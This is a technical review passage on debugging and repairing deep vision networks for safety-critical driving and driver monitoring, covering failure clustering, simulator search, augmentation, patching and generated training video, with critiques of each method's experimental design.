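|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 61,063 | 1,615 / 1,648 | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Eye closure | 1,704 | 160 / 153 | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
| Head pose | 16,013 | 481 / 438 | 44.07 | 66.30 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
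| Facial landmarks | 16,013 | 502 / 659 | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs (real) | 29,416 | 704 / 597 | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Glasses (real) | 7,916 | 258 / 212 | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but selecting images at random achieved most of this improvement. For the last four networks in the table, random selection produced 92 to 97 percent of HUDD's improvement. HUDD's clearest advantage was on eye closure, where it was 2.08 points better than random selection, or about 88 of the 4,232 test images. On the real photographs, it was ahead by only 0.30 and 0.37 points.

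SAFE's lead over random selection was larger, ranging from 0.47 points on glasses to 5.34 on facial landmarks. The landmark lead is partly due to more training data, because 659 images were labelled for SAFE and only 502 for random selection. On glasses, SAFE typically found two clusters and HUDD found 14, but their accuracies did not differ significantly, so sorting the errors more finely apparently did not help there.

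Even these modest advantages may overstate how well HUDD and SAFE work, because the clusters were built from errors on the same test images later used to measure the improvement. Both methods therefore selected new images similar to those on which the network would be retested, while random selection did not. A fairer experiment would build the clusters from errors on one set of images and measure accuracy on another.

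Much of the overall gain, even with random images, may come from training the network for longer, since very few new images were enough to raise accuracy. For one baseline in HUDD's paper, the researchers labelled the same number of random images but kept only those the network got wrong. For head pose, the paper lists an average of 12.7 such images. The researchers duplicated them to make 697, and accuracy still rose to 66.73 percent, slightly more than with 481 random images. The original eye-closure network classified only 87 percent of its own training images correctly, which suggests that it had more to learn from them. No baseline continued the training on the original data alone, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of the new images.

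SAFE's results do not independently replicate HUDD's, because the two teams overlap and used the same networks and data.

### SEDE: searching a simulator for the same failure

HUDD and SAFE can only select from existing images, while SEDE generates new ones to match a group of failures. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) used HUDD to group a network's errors on real photographs, then searched for simulator settings that produced images similar to those in each group.

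Each simulator draws a human head from a list of settings, such as the angles of the head and the position of the lamp. The simpler of the two simulators had 13 settings, and the more detailed one had 23. SEDE searches these settings with a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 25 lists. In each of 100 rounds, it combines lists, changes them randomly and retains the best.

To decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster, SEDE feeds it to the network and compares heatmaps. Let m be the cluster's most central image and r the distance from m to the cluster's farthest member. The normalised distance of a new image x is

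d(x) = distance(x, m) / r

and x belongs to the cluster if d(x) is at most 1. If the radius is 0.12 and the new heatmap lies 0.09 from the central one, d is 0.75 and the image belongs.

SEDE runs three searches for each cluster:

1. It looks for images that belong to the cluster but differ from each other as much as possible. Otherwise, all of them might happen to have blue eyes, and the method could mistake eye colour for a cause.
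2. Near each of these images, it looks for one in the cluster that the network gets wrong.
3. Near each wrong image, it looks for one that the network gets right.

A rule-learning algorithm then compares the settings of images the model got wrong with those of images it got right. In one example, the first rule predicts an error if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees. For the remaining images, a second rule predicts a correct answer if the turn is below 13.34 degrees, and a third predicts an error if the head is turned by more than 30 degrees and tilted by more than 60. The rules therefore predict an error for a head turned by 40 degrees if it is tilted by 70, but not if it is tilted by 20.

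Finally, the simulator produces more images that satisfy the rules for failure. The angle of each head is set in the simulator, so the images need no manual labelling. SEDE fine-tunes the network on these images together with all of the original real images and 5 percent of the original simulated ones. It uses every real image because there are few of them and each may be the only example of a rare situation. Fahmy and colleagues keep some of the original simulated images because these cover head positions missing from the real ones, but they limit the number so that the network does not learn features found only in simulation, such as unusually regular faces.

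The tests covered one landmark network and two head-pose networks, trained on simulated images and then fine-tuned on a mixture of simulated and real ones. Before retraining with SEDE, their accuracy on real images was 80.1, 51.7 and 51.0 percent. Fahmy and colleagues report that SEDE raised accuracy by 18 points at most. That figure alone does not show how much the rules helped, because random images alone had brought larger gains in the HUDD experiments.

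### Simulated images and real photographs

A simulator can only reproduce failures that its settings can express. SEDE found matching images for 27 of the 31 clusters of real errors, but for one of these 27 it could not find any image that made the network fail. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw, caused the original errors in that cluster. More detailed control seems to help, since for the two head-pose networks SEDE matched all 11 clusters with the detailed simulator but only 7 of 10 with the simple one.

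The detailed simulator took 100 seconds to draw an image, compared with 20 for the simple one, and the three searches took an average of 400 hours per cluster with it, compared with 80. Labelling a few hundred real photographs may well cost less than running these searches, provided the developers have some that show the failure.

Matching heatmaps also do not guarantee that the network processes simulated images exactly as it does camera images. For the simple head-pose simulator, SEDE's images were on average 80.7 percent closer to the centre of their cluster than randomly chosen simulated errors were. For facial landmarks, they were only 24.9 percent closer.

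Before SEDE, the networks' accuracy differed widely between simulated and real images. The first head-pose network was right on 87.1 percent of simulated test images but only 51.7 percent of real ones. The second, trained with a more detailed simulator, scored 85.2 and 51.0 percent, so the extra detail had not improved accuracy on real faces. The landmark network was better on real images, with 80.1 percent against 43.2 percent on simulated ones, probably because it was fine-tuned on 6,000 real images and 3,000 simulated ones. Each head-pose network had only 476 real images among about 20,000.

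Real photographs contain the noise, lighting and clutter that the camera will record, but they may come from a narrow sample. The real head-pose images showed only two people, one for training and one for testing, because Fahmy and colleagues excluded the others in the dataset, who sat too far from the camera. An error found in this test could therefore depend on the angle of the head or on a peculiarity of one person's face. A simulator, unlike a fixed set of photographs, makes it possible to check by putting a different face at the same angle.

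Developers can also combine the two kinds of data, for example by using failure clusters to guide style transfer onto existing training images or by generating scenes with video models.

### Is a cluster a cause?

All three papers call their groups "root cause clusters". HUDD's paper adopts a standard definition, in which a root cause is the source of a defect and removing it reduces or eliminates the defect. Finding something that a group of errors has in common is not enough to meet this definition.

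The main evidence for HUDD and SAFE comes from the simulator settings. The researchers listed values of certain settings that they expected to cause trouble, such as gaze angles at the boundary between two classes. They counted a cluster as explained if one of these settings varied at least 50 percent less within the cluster than among all errors and its average in the cluster was near a listed value. For HUDD, 87, 57 and 88 percent of clusters were explained for gaze, eye closure and head pose, respectively. The median results for SAFE were 86, 100 and 90 percent.

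This test is easier to pass than it appears. The boundaries between gaze classes are 45 degrees apart, and an average counts as near a boundary if it is within a quarter of that distance, so half of all possible angles qualify. A cluster of images that shared only a random gaze angle would have a 50% chance of passing on that setting, and it could also pass on another.

In the SAFE paper, Attaoui and colleagues also showed 19 doctoral students images from clusters and asked them to choose the common feature from a list. The students answered correctly 89 percent of the time with five images and 74 percent with 15, though the difference was not statistically significant. This supports inspecting only five images per cluster. However, the test measured whether students recognised the common feature, which they could do even if it was unrelated to the errors.

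Counting how often a feature appears in correctly classified images can help show whether it is merely correlated with the errors. The gaze network was wrong on about 4 percent of 132,630 test images. Suppose 300 of those errors form a cluster of heads turned to the left, and 7,400 test images in total show such heads. An error rate of 4 percent would produce about 300 errors among those 7,400 images anyway, so turning the head would not make the network less reliable.

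In the head-pose experiment, the training images showed six simulated faces and the test images showed a seventh. The network was right on 94 percent of the training images and 44 percent of the test images. The simulator had chosen head positions at random for both sets, so something about the seventh face was probably a major cause of the errors. But every error involved that face, so clustering could not separate it out, and most clusters appeared to be about head angles instead. Only two of HUDD's 17 clusters hinted at the face, because they showed white teeth that were not visible in the training images.

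SEDE comes closer to a causal test because it compares images the network gets wrong with similar ones it gets right. Fahmy and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 80 percent in the regions SEDE's rules describe. A rule that predicts errors this well is useful even if it does not identify the cause, because a safety engineer can estimate how often drivers will be in the region it describes.

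But the rules also include features that do not distinguish errors from correct answers. When a setting has the same range in the images the network gets wrong and the images it gets right, the rule-learning algorithm leaves that setting out, and SEDE adds it back to describe the cluster more completely. If all the heads in both groups look upwards, the final rule will include looking upwards. To find out whether the upward angle affects the network's answers, an engineer would have to change it while keeping the face, light and other settings the same, and see whether the answers changed.

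Retraining is another way to test whether a cluster of failures has a real cause in the training data. If a cluster of half-closed eyes does, adding images of half-closed eyes should reduce the errors in that cluster more than adding the same number of other images would. HUDD and SAFE report accuracy after retraining only over all test images. The chosen images improved it somewhat more than random ones did, but these results don't show whether each group of images reduced the failures it was chosen to fix.

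## Spreading a failure's appearance over the training set: DeepRepair and FSGMix

HUDD and SAFE choose from a large pool of new images, and SEDE needs a simulator. Developers may have only the original training set and a few hundred images that the deployed model got wrong. If they fine-tune on so few images, the model overfits to them. Two methods from 2020 instead use the failures to guide how they alter the original training images, which are plentiful and already labeled.

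DeepRepair and FSGMix both build on AugMix, a general augmentation method. AugMix applies several simple alterations to a training image, such as rotation or a change of contrast. It then averages the results pixel by pixel into one image, using random weights.

### FSGMix: learning the proportions from failures

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, let the failures determine the proportions. Take a failed image x with the correct label y, and let T₁, …, T_N be the available alterations. Their method, FSGMix, searches for weights w₁, …, w_N that minimise

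J( f(w₁T₁(x) + … + w_N T_N(x)), y )

where f is the deployed network and J is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. In other words, it looks for a mixture that the network classifies correctly.

Suppose the network mistakes a dog for a cat. The search might end with a weight of 0.7 on the version with adjusted contrast and 0.3 on the rotated version. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first and 100 in the second then gets a brightness of 170. FSGMix repeats the search for every failure, fits a probability distribution to the resulting lists of weights, and draws new weights from it. With these it makes two altered versions, x′ and x″, of each training image and minimises

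J(f(x), y) + λ JS(f(x), f(x′), f(x″))

The first term trains the network on the unaltered image. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's predictions for the original and its two altered versions differ, and it is zero when all three match. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this second term. With only two classes, if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one altered version but 0.3 for the other, the divergence is about 0.19.

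The weights describe an alteration that corrects a failure, not the one that caused it. This makes sense for the failed images, because the second term pulls the network's output on the raw image towards its output on the corrected version. It is less clear why applying the same weights to a clean training image should help.

Ren and colleagues tested FSGMix on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR10. They degraded the test images with a random mixture of the same seven alterations that the repair used, chose 1,000 misclassified images as known failures and tested the repaired network on the remaining misclassified images. Fine-tuning on the known failures alone corrected 13.7 percent of the remaining ones, compared with 22.3 percent for AugMix and 26.9 percent for FSGMix. When the training also included the 50,000 original images, AugMix reached 26.3 percent and FSGMix 27.2 percent, so the guidance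 added only 0.9 percentage points. On images degraded with three other mixtures, this version of FSGMix scored only 18.9 to 23.1 percent.

### DeepRepair: copying the look of failed images

AugMix and FSGMix can only combine alterations that someone has programmed. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) adds style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another while keeping the first image's objects and outlines. This can give a clear training image the appearance of a foggy image that the model got wrong, without anyone having to write a formula for fog.

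DeepRepair first sorts the failures into five clusters of similar images, so that each look gets its turn. (HUDD clusters heatmaps; DeepRepair clusters the images.) When it needs a style from a cluster, it picks failure j with a probability proportional to

1 − d_j / (d₁ + … + d_n)

where d_j is the failure's distance from the centre of the cluster. The formula is meant to favour typical failures, but it barely does so. In a cluster of 200 images, a failure exactly at the centre gets a factor of 1, and one at twice the average distance gets 0.99. The clusters matter mainly because a rare look can supply a style as often as a common one.

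A clear photograph of a dog would go through the method as follows:

1. DeepRepair makes three altered copies. For each, it draws a first alteration from nine ordinary ones and five styles, one per cluster, and may then add one or two ordinary alterations. The first copy takes on the style of a foggy failure and is then rotated slightly, while the other two get only ordinary alterations.
2. It averages the copies with random weights, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a pixel has a brightness of 180, 120 and 100 in the three copies, the average is 146.
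3. It blends the result with the original. If the original pixel was 100 and the altered image gets a weight of 0.4, the final brightness is about 118.
4. It makes a second altered image in the same way and trains the network with the same two-part loss as FSGMix.

If all 14 first alterations are equally likely, about 73 percent of the altered images include at least one copy in a failure's style. The network does not train on the failed images themselves. The loss includes the clean images throughout training, which helps the network keep its earlier skills.

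### Results on fifteen corruptions

Yu and colleagues trained three networks on clean CIFAR10 images. They then applied fifteen software corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, to the 10,000 test images at five strengths each. For each corruption, they used 1,000 misclassified images to guide the repair and the remaining ones to test it, so every network started at 0 percent accuracy. For four of the corruptions, the table gives the percentage of these remaining images that the repaired networks classified correctly. FSGMix is evidently the baseline that Yu and colleagues call "Few-Shot".

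| Network | Method | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | FSGMix | 15.7 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| AllConvNet | AugMix | 36.2 | 47.9 | 29.9 | 40.4 |
| AllConvNet | DeepRepair | 55.2 | 69.0 | 49.1 | 46.1 |
| DenseNet | FSGMix | 13.3 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| DenseNet | AugMix | 48.2 | 64.6 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| DenseNet | DeepRepair | 61.5 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
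| WideResNet | FSGMix | 12.5 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet | AugMix | 65.6 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| WideResNet | DeepRepair | 67.8 | 75.0 | 67.1 | 65.0 |

Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, DeepRepair beat AugMix by 16.6 points on AllConvNet and 6.8 on DenseNet. On WideResNet, neither was clearly better. DeepRepair also far outperformed three other augmentation methods and SENSEI, which searches for the most harmful variant of each training image.

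FSGMix scored barely above the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten classes. This is strange because FSGMix uses the same loss as AugMix and had matched its performance in its own paper. Yu and colleagues don't explain the result.

They report that the repair did not reduce AllConvNet's accuracy on clean images, which was about 93 percent, and that it considerably raised the accuracy of the other two networks. Some of that rise may come from the extra training, which could last up to 500 passes through the data. As with HUDD, the overall accuracy can also hide new errors.

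Clustering added between 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points on average. Much of that gain came from individual large differences, such as 61.5 percent with clustering against 43.9 percent without it for DenseNet on Gaussian noise. But each repair used failures from only one corruption, so this experiment could not show whether clustering separates fog from noise.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PatchNAS*, later ran a harder test with only 100 known failures. DeepRepair's average fell to between 31 and 32 percent on the three kinds of network. FSGMix scored 22.4 percent on AllConvNet, 28.7 on WideResNet and 31.7 on DenseNet, much closer to DeepRepair than before. The two papers may have started from differently trained networks, so the smaller number of failures may not explain the whole fall. Fang and colleagues also tested a mix of failures from all fifteen corruptions, where clustering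 should be most useful. In that test, DeepRepair scored lower than plain AugMix on AllConvNet and WideResNet, and 2.6 points higher on DenseNet. DeepRepair's large lead therefore seems to depend on having many failures of one kind.

### When the alteration destroys the label

Augmented images need no new labeling because each keeps the label of the original. Keeping the label is reasonable for a stop sign in mild fog, but not when the fog hides the sign.

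In a simple model of fog, a pixel of brightness B becomes

tB + (1 − t)A

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose the letters on the sign have a brightness of 230, the background has 80, and A is 200. With t = 0.5, the letters become 215 and the background 140, which is still a clear difference. With t = 0.01, they differ by only 1.5 levels, and camera noise would erase that. There is still a stop sign at the crossing, but the image contains almost no evidence of it. A network trained to recognise it anyway must rely on its surroundings, and may then report stop signs at crossings that have none.

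In FSGMix and DeepRepair, the loss compares only the prediction for the unaltered image with the label, but the agreement term has a similar effect to applying the label to the altered image as well. It trains the network to be as confident about the hidden sign as about the visible one. A low confidence score would be better for the hidden sign, and monitors that check the network's output depend on it.

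DeepRepair reduces this danger by blending in the original image, which gets half the weight on average, and by using a style transfer that keeps outlines. Heavier fog is safer to use as an example of what the network should reject. In *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) take roughly this approach. They strengthen an alteration until the classifier first makes a mistake, then check by eye that a person can still recognise the image. They also make extreme versions that neither people nor networks can recognise, and treat these as out-of-distribution.

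Visibility is not the only condition. A handwritten 6 remains perfectly clear when turned by 180 degrees, but its correct label is now 9.

### From software corruptions to real weather

Software generated all fifteen corruptions in the DeepRepair tests. Real rain leaves drops on the lens, makes the road reflective and leads other drivers to switch on their headlights. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but style transfer has no direct information about distance.

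Some evidence suggests that robustness to one alteration carries over to others. Yu and colleagues found that repairing AllConvNet with failures from one corruption also improved its accuracy on the others. Xiao and colleagues added only blurred images to the training sets of several classifiers, and average accuracy on a mixture of normal and altered images rose from 49.3 to 79.7 percent, even though only one of the six alterations in the test was blur. But both results show transfer only between alterations made in software, and FSGMix lost accuracy even when only the proportions of its alterations changed.

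The head-pose networks in the SEDE experiments were much less accurate on real images than on simulated ones, which is a reason for caution about moving to real cameras. Style transfer could in principle avoid part of this gap by taking its styles from real failures, but Yu and colleagues used synthetic failures in their experiments, so they did not test this.

In *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021) repaired failures on real medical images by fine-tuning, without style transfer. One of their models detected catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts. Fine-tuning on its failures alone lowered its accuracy on previously correct cases from 100 to 64 percent. When half of the training examples were previously correct cases, accuracy on such cases was 86 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 59 to 78 percent. On images of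 tissue samples, the same mixture fixed many failures but lowered overall accuracy from 91 to 88 percent, because the model had made few errors to begin with and fine-tuning introduced more errors than it fixed.

### Repairing object detectors

A detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, so results from CIFAR10 may not carry over. In *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, Yue (2023) compared seven repair approaches on detectors including Faster R-CNN and DETR, using COCO images with software corruptions. Under corruption, missed objects increased more than any other kind of error, and detection of small objects degraded most.

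Fine-tuning on the original and failed images together gave the best results overall, ahead of fine-tuning on the failures alone, though Yue observed catastrophic forgetting in the fine-tuning methods generally. More elaborate augmentation didn't help much. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, did worse than plain fine-tuning. An improved form of Mosaic, which combines several images into one, improved detection of small objects but worsened it for large ones.

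A simplified DeepRepair did well on low contrast, but in a pilot experiment it failed to beat fine-tuning despite using about 30 times as much computing time. Yue then replaced the style transfer with the software that had produced the corruption. Accuracy on the failures was much higher, and accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. Style transfer had evidently reproduced only part of the corruption, and real fog is likely to be harder to copy than a corruption that software applies in a regular way.

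Another approach recalibrates the detector's normalisation statistics. Many networks standardise each internal signal a as

(a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, stored during training. If fog changes how the signal is distributed, the stored numbers no longer fit. Suppose μ was 10 and σ was 4 in clear weather, but they are 14 and 2 in fog. A signal of 16 then gives 1.5 with the old statistics and 1 with the new ones. Recalibration measures new values on images from the new conditions and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

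In Yue's experiments, the benefit varied with the detector and the corruption. Direct recalibration suited only detectors that had updated these statistics during training, so Yue instead recalibrated on image classification and applied the result to detection. This allows one recalibration to be used for several detectors, but statistics measured in fog may fit clear images less well.

### PatchNAS: adding a small network

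Fang and colleagues object to retraining the whole model for every new place or kind of weather. Their method, PatchNAS, freezes the deployed network and adds a small patch that acts only on suspicious images.

A network processes an image in several stages. For each failure, PatchNAS estimates how strongly small changes to each stage's weights would affect the prediction, and treats the stage with the largest value as the faulty one. It then trains a gate to predict these values for new images. Suppose the gate predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 for three stages and the threshold is 1. The sum is 1.4, so the gate turns on the patch at the second stage. If the input to that stage is M, the next stage receives

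S(M) + K(M)

where S is the original stage and K is the patch. If the gate stays off, the next stage receives S(M) alone and the network behaves exactly as before. PatchNAS chooses the patch's design by testing 200 candidates on tasks that need no human labels, such as working out how far an image has been rotated.

In the tests with 100 failures, PatchNAS corrected an average of 37.4 percent of the remaining failures on AllConvNet, 35.1 on WideResNet and 34.4 on DenseNet, 2 to 6 points more than DeepRepair. Most of its repairs took less than ten minutes, while many competing methods took hours. An update required sending only 8 to 23 percent as many parameters as a full new model. However, unlike the other methods, PatchNAS needed a large set of unlabelled images from the corrupted environment to design the patch.

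The gate is a runtime monitor, so its mistakes affect the repair. Its AUROC was mostly above 90 percent but fell to about 80 percent for AllConvNet on brightness changes. The frozen weights guarantee unchanged predictions only for images that don't activate the gate, although Fang and colleagues state that performance on normal images will not degrade. Between 3 and 6 percent of the original training images activated the gate, and the patch could change the prediction for any of them. The system must also keep running the gate, and a fleet with different patches for different regions would have more versions to test.

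### InputReflector: borrowing the answer from a training image

InputReflector, a method by Xiao and colleagues, compares each new image with the training set and leaves the network and its stages unchanged. One auxiliary network measures the distance to the nearest training image. If the distance is small, the system uses the original classifier's label, and if it is very large, the system raises an alarm. For distances in between, a second auxiliary network finds the most similar training image, and the system returns that image's label. For example, the original classifier labelled a blurry dress as a pullover, but the nearest training image was a dress, so InputReflector returned the correct label.

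On CIFAR10 and two simpler image sets, InputReflector's average accuracy was 80.1 percent, not significantly different from the 79.7 percent achieved by retraining with blurred images. InputReflector could also reject images too unfamiliar to classify, and it avoided the loss of accuracy on normal images that retraining on badly chosen examples can cause. When Xiao and colleagues added adversarial images to the training data, ResNet-20's accuracy on normal CIFAR10 images fell from 81.6 to 75.4 percent, compared with 83.0 percent using InputReflector.

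InputReflector is slower, taking 2.86 seconds compared with 0.98 for the retrained classifier in the paper's measurements. It also has to store a numerical description of every training image for the search. Borrowing a label from a training image works when each image has a single label, but a street scene may contain ten road users, and no training image is likely to have the same objects in the same places. To use the method in a car's detector, developers would have to apply it to each detected box separately, so it could not help with objects the detector missed.

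## Generated driving video as corner-case training data

A driving video generator can, in principle, put a person with a walking frame on a crossing, whereas style transfer can only change how an existing scene looks, for example by making a clear street foggy. The generator is a neural network, trained on recordings of many drives, that turns a description of a scene into video from all of a car's cameras. The description usually includes a map, the car's own path and a three-dimensional box for every road user. Because the developers supply the boxes, they have the labels before the video exists. SEDE's simulator also provides labels in advance, but a generator learns from real recordings what streets look like.

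Three recent systems use generated video to train object detectors, but they differ in how the generated content is chosen. Dream4Drive adds objects to randomly chosen scenes. M4World uses one rare object, picked by hand. DriveDreamer-RSI looks for the scenes where the detector scores worst by evaluating it offline on recordings that people have already labelled. None of the three uses warnings from a monitor in a vehicle to choose what to generate.

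### Dream4Drive: comparing detectors after equal training

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) begin *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* by objecting that earlier researchers usually trained a detector on synthetic video and then on real video, for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as the real-only detector they compared it with. A detector that has not finished learning will improve with more epochs on almost any reasonable data.

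Zeng and colleagues therefore also trained the real-only detector for the extra epochs. On nuScenes, with 28,130 real frames at low resolution, its mAP rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Detectors trained with video from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, all lower than the detector trained longer on real video alone.

Their own system, Dream4Drive, edits real recordings:

1. It estimates how far away each surface in the background is, which way the surface faces and where the edges are.
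2. It places a 3D model, such as a bus, in the scene and moves it along a straight line. From the known position and lens of each camera, it draws the bus as that camera would see it.
3. A video generator combines the background information with the drawn bus and adds shadows and reflections.

The box used to place the bus also serves as its label. Zeng and colleagues made ten videos for each of seven scenes, inserting an object from a different class in each video. They took six frames from each of the 70 videos, which gave 420 synthetic frames. This was 1.5 percent of the number of real frames, so adding them hardly lengthened an epoch. The table gives the mAP at a higher resolution for three training lengths. The middle column shows the results when the researchers pasted the drawn objects into the images without using the generator.

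| Training length | Real video only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The benefit of the synthetic frames shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 as training got longer. Doubling the training on real video added 6.1 points, more than the synthetic frames added at any training length. Simple pasting was almost as good as the generator at first but added nothing when training was tripled, so realistic shadows and reflections seem to matter more once the detector is well trained.

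The effect also varied by object class. After triple training, the synthetic frames raised the average precision for buses from 36.7 to 40.8 and for construction vehicles from 13.2 to 16.4, but lowered it for bicycles from 45.4 to 43.9. All these scores come from the ordinary nuScenes validation scenes. Dream4Drive can also generate near-collision scenes, but the experiments did not measure whether the detector improved on such scenes.

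### M4World: a truck hidden behind trees

A generator cannot easily draw an object missing from its training recordings. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a truck loaded with large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

Their generator accepts a box, a class, a reference picture and a written description for each object. But they found that general driving data did not give reliable control over rare objects, so they adapt the generator separately to each rare case. Half of the clips for this training show the rare object and the other half show ordinary driving, which is a form of replay. The training changes only adapters, which are small modules added to the network, and leaves the original weights fixed. A few hundred training steps are enough.

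Cheng and colleagues used the adapted generator to make 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips. Of the 99 labelled tree-truck boxes in the test set, a detector trained on the real clips alone found one (1.0 percent), while a detector trained on both real and synthetic clips found 69 (69.7 percent). The mAP on ordinary data was 66.7 without the synthetic clips and 66.8 with them. Longer training cannot explain the gain in detected boxes, because the synthetic clips made the training set only 1 percent larger.

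However, the 99 boxes probably show only a few trucks. At ten frames a second, one truck in view for ten seconds could supply about a hundred boxes. The paper does not say whether the test trucks appear in the clips used to adapt the generator. If they do, the detector may have learned to recognise those trucks, and a fairer test would use trucks from new recordings.

The experiment also lacks a simpler comparison with a detector trained on the few real clips repeated many times. Recall does not measure false alarms, but the steady mAP suggests that the detector did not start reporting trucks wherever there were roadside trees.

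### DriveDreamer-RSI: from weak scenes to new training video

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to generate. RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement", which here means that each round uses the results of the previous one. Its detector, StreamPETR, finds objects in three dimensions from six cameras. The data is nuScenes, with 700 training and 150 validation scenes.

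Each round starts by testing the detector on the validation scenes and selecting the 75 with the lowest scores. In each selected scene, the system identifies up to four weak classes, those that score furthest below the detector's overall result for the same class. For example, one scene might be a junction where the detector does badly on motorcycles and barriers.

The system does not edit the validation scene itself. It looks for training clips with a similar layout and a similar movement of the car, using the score

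similarity = 0.7 × layout similarity + 0.3 × motion similarity

A clip with a layout similarity of 0.9 and a motion similarity of 0.5 scores 0.78. The system keeps 16 clips per target, or 1,200 per round.

An agent built on a GPT-6 model then edits the first frame of each clip. It receives the weak validation scene, the list of weak classes and the current state of the training clip. It can insert an object, change the weather or submit the result. After each edit, it receives the new image and a message about whether the edit worked, and can try something else.

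Inserting a motorcycle takes three steps, called pick, draw and refit. First, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, picks a spot for the motorcycle in the image. The system converts this spot into a 3D box using the camera's calibration, the shape of the road and the usual size of a motorcycle. Next, an image editor draws the motorcycle in roughly that area. The drawn motorcycle may be a little too far left or too small, so a second vision-language model finds it in the edited image, and the system refits the 3D box to it. The system rejects the edit if the box is geometrically implausible or if the pixels inside it have not changed.

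A video generator turns the edited frame into video for all six cameras, following planned positions for each object. Yao and colleagues train the detector on the real data and all synthetic video made so far, then test it again to find the targets for the next round. Between rounds, the agent keeps notes on which edits tend to succeed, for instance that a second bus rarely fits in the same scene, and on which kinds of edit came before better detection scores.

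### Results and ablations

The main baseline, dataset replay, regenerates the whole training set with the original objects in their original places. This is unrelated to the replay used to protect against forgetting. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, orientation and speed.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
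| Real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| Dataset replay | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| DriveDreamer-RSI, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| DriveDreamer-RSI, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

The final mAP was 4.09 points higher than dataset replay's, with about half as many synthetic frames. Round 1 added 4.35 points, most of the improvement over real data. Both scores rose again in round 2, and the two later rounds together added 1.81 points of mAP, compared with only 0.93 without the agent's notes.

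The notes made the agent more efficient. In round 3, 86.9 percent of its insertions succeeded with notes and 66.1 percent without, and it made 1.14 attempts per scene with notes and 1.64 without. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.99 successful insertions per scene with notes and 1.08 without, so the better detection score did not come from inserting more objects. The notes may have led to better choices of object or to fewer faulty labels.

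Yao and colleagues also compared targeted scenes with randomly chosen ones. The agent inserted objects in 97 percent of the clips when it had a target, but in 34 percent when it had a random scene and no list of weak classes. The paper does not report how well a detector trained on the random clips performs, so this comparison does not show whether targets improve the detector.

Dataset replay cannot fill that gap because it adds no new objects. Dream4Drive's results suggest that inserting objects helps even in randomly chosen scenes, so some of the 4.09 points could come from adding any objects at all. Similarly, the later rounds both changed the targets and nearly tripled the amount of synthetic video, and no experiment added that much video while keeping the first targets.

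Zeng and colleagues' argument about equal training applies here too. All the detectors trained for 24 epochs, but adding synthetic frames makes each epoch longer. With 0.48 synthetic frames per real one, 24 epochs contain as many frames as about 36 epochs of real data alone, which may explain part of the lead over real-only training. Longer epochs cannot explain the lead over dataset replay, which had the longest epochs. However, the paper's formula describes each round's detector as an update of the previous one. If every round added 24 epochs to the same detector, the final one had far more training than the replay detector.

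### Choosing targets and measuring gains on the same scenes

The detector never trains on a validation image, but the validation scenes still influence its training because they determine which street layouts the agent edits and which classes it inserts. The system then measures its success on the same 150 scenes, half of which were targets in each round.

Suppose retraining adds 6 points in scenes like the targets and 2 points elsewhere. If half of the validation scenes are like the targets, the average gain is 4 points. In a new city where only a fifth of the scenes are like the targets, the average gain is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 points. (The mAP is not a simple average over scenes, but the effect is similar.) The agent's notes add to the problem because they favour edits that improved the score on the validation scenes. Dataset replay uses no information from those scenes, so its score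 has no such advantage. HUDD and SAFE had a related weakness because they built their clusters from errors on the test images.

A scene's low score is partly bad luck, so the 75 weakest scenes would probably improve somewhat in any second test with a newly trained detector. Yao and colleagues largely remove this effect by reporting the score on all 150 scenes, avoiding the common mistake of reporting it only on the weakest.

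A better test would choose the targets on one set of scenes and measure the result once on another, such as the 150 further scenes that nuScenes reserves for testing. It would also compare the detector with one trained on randomly targeted clips, using equal numbers of inserted objects, synthetic frames and training steps. If the targeted version still did better by about the same margin, the choice of targets would be the likely reason.

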